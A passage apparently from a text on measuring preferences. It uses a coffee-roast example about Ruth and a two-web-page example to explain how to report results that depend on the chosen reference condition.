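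| Whose evaluation counts if she changes | Ruth after a month of equal amounts of both, since she knows both coffees by then |
| Suspected causes still present | Her expensive grinder for light roast |
| Results under other defensible conditions | Dark at home, light at work |

The last row shows how much the result depends on the choice of reference condition. If Ruth prefers dark roast under every condition someone could reasonably defend, the company doesn't need to settle which condition is best. If her preference changes between those conditions, the company should report both results and say which judgement decides between them.

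For a group, the record should also give the share of people whose choices change between conditions and any assumption about what those people prefer. In the example with two web pages, the company should report the range from 40 to 70 per cent alongside the 57 per cent. It should also say that the 57 per cent applies to all its customers only if the people swayed by the recommendation have the same preferences as everyone else.
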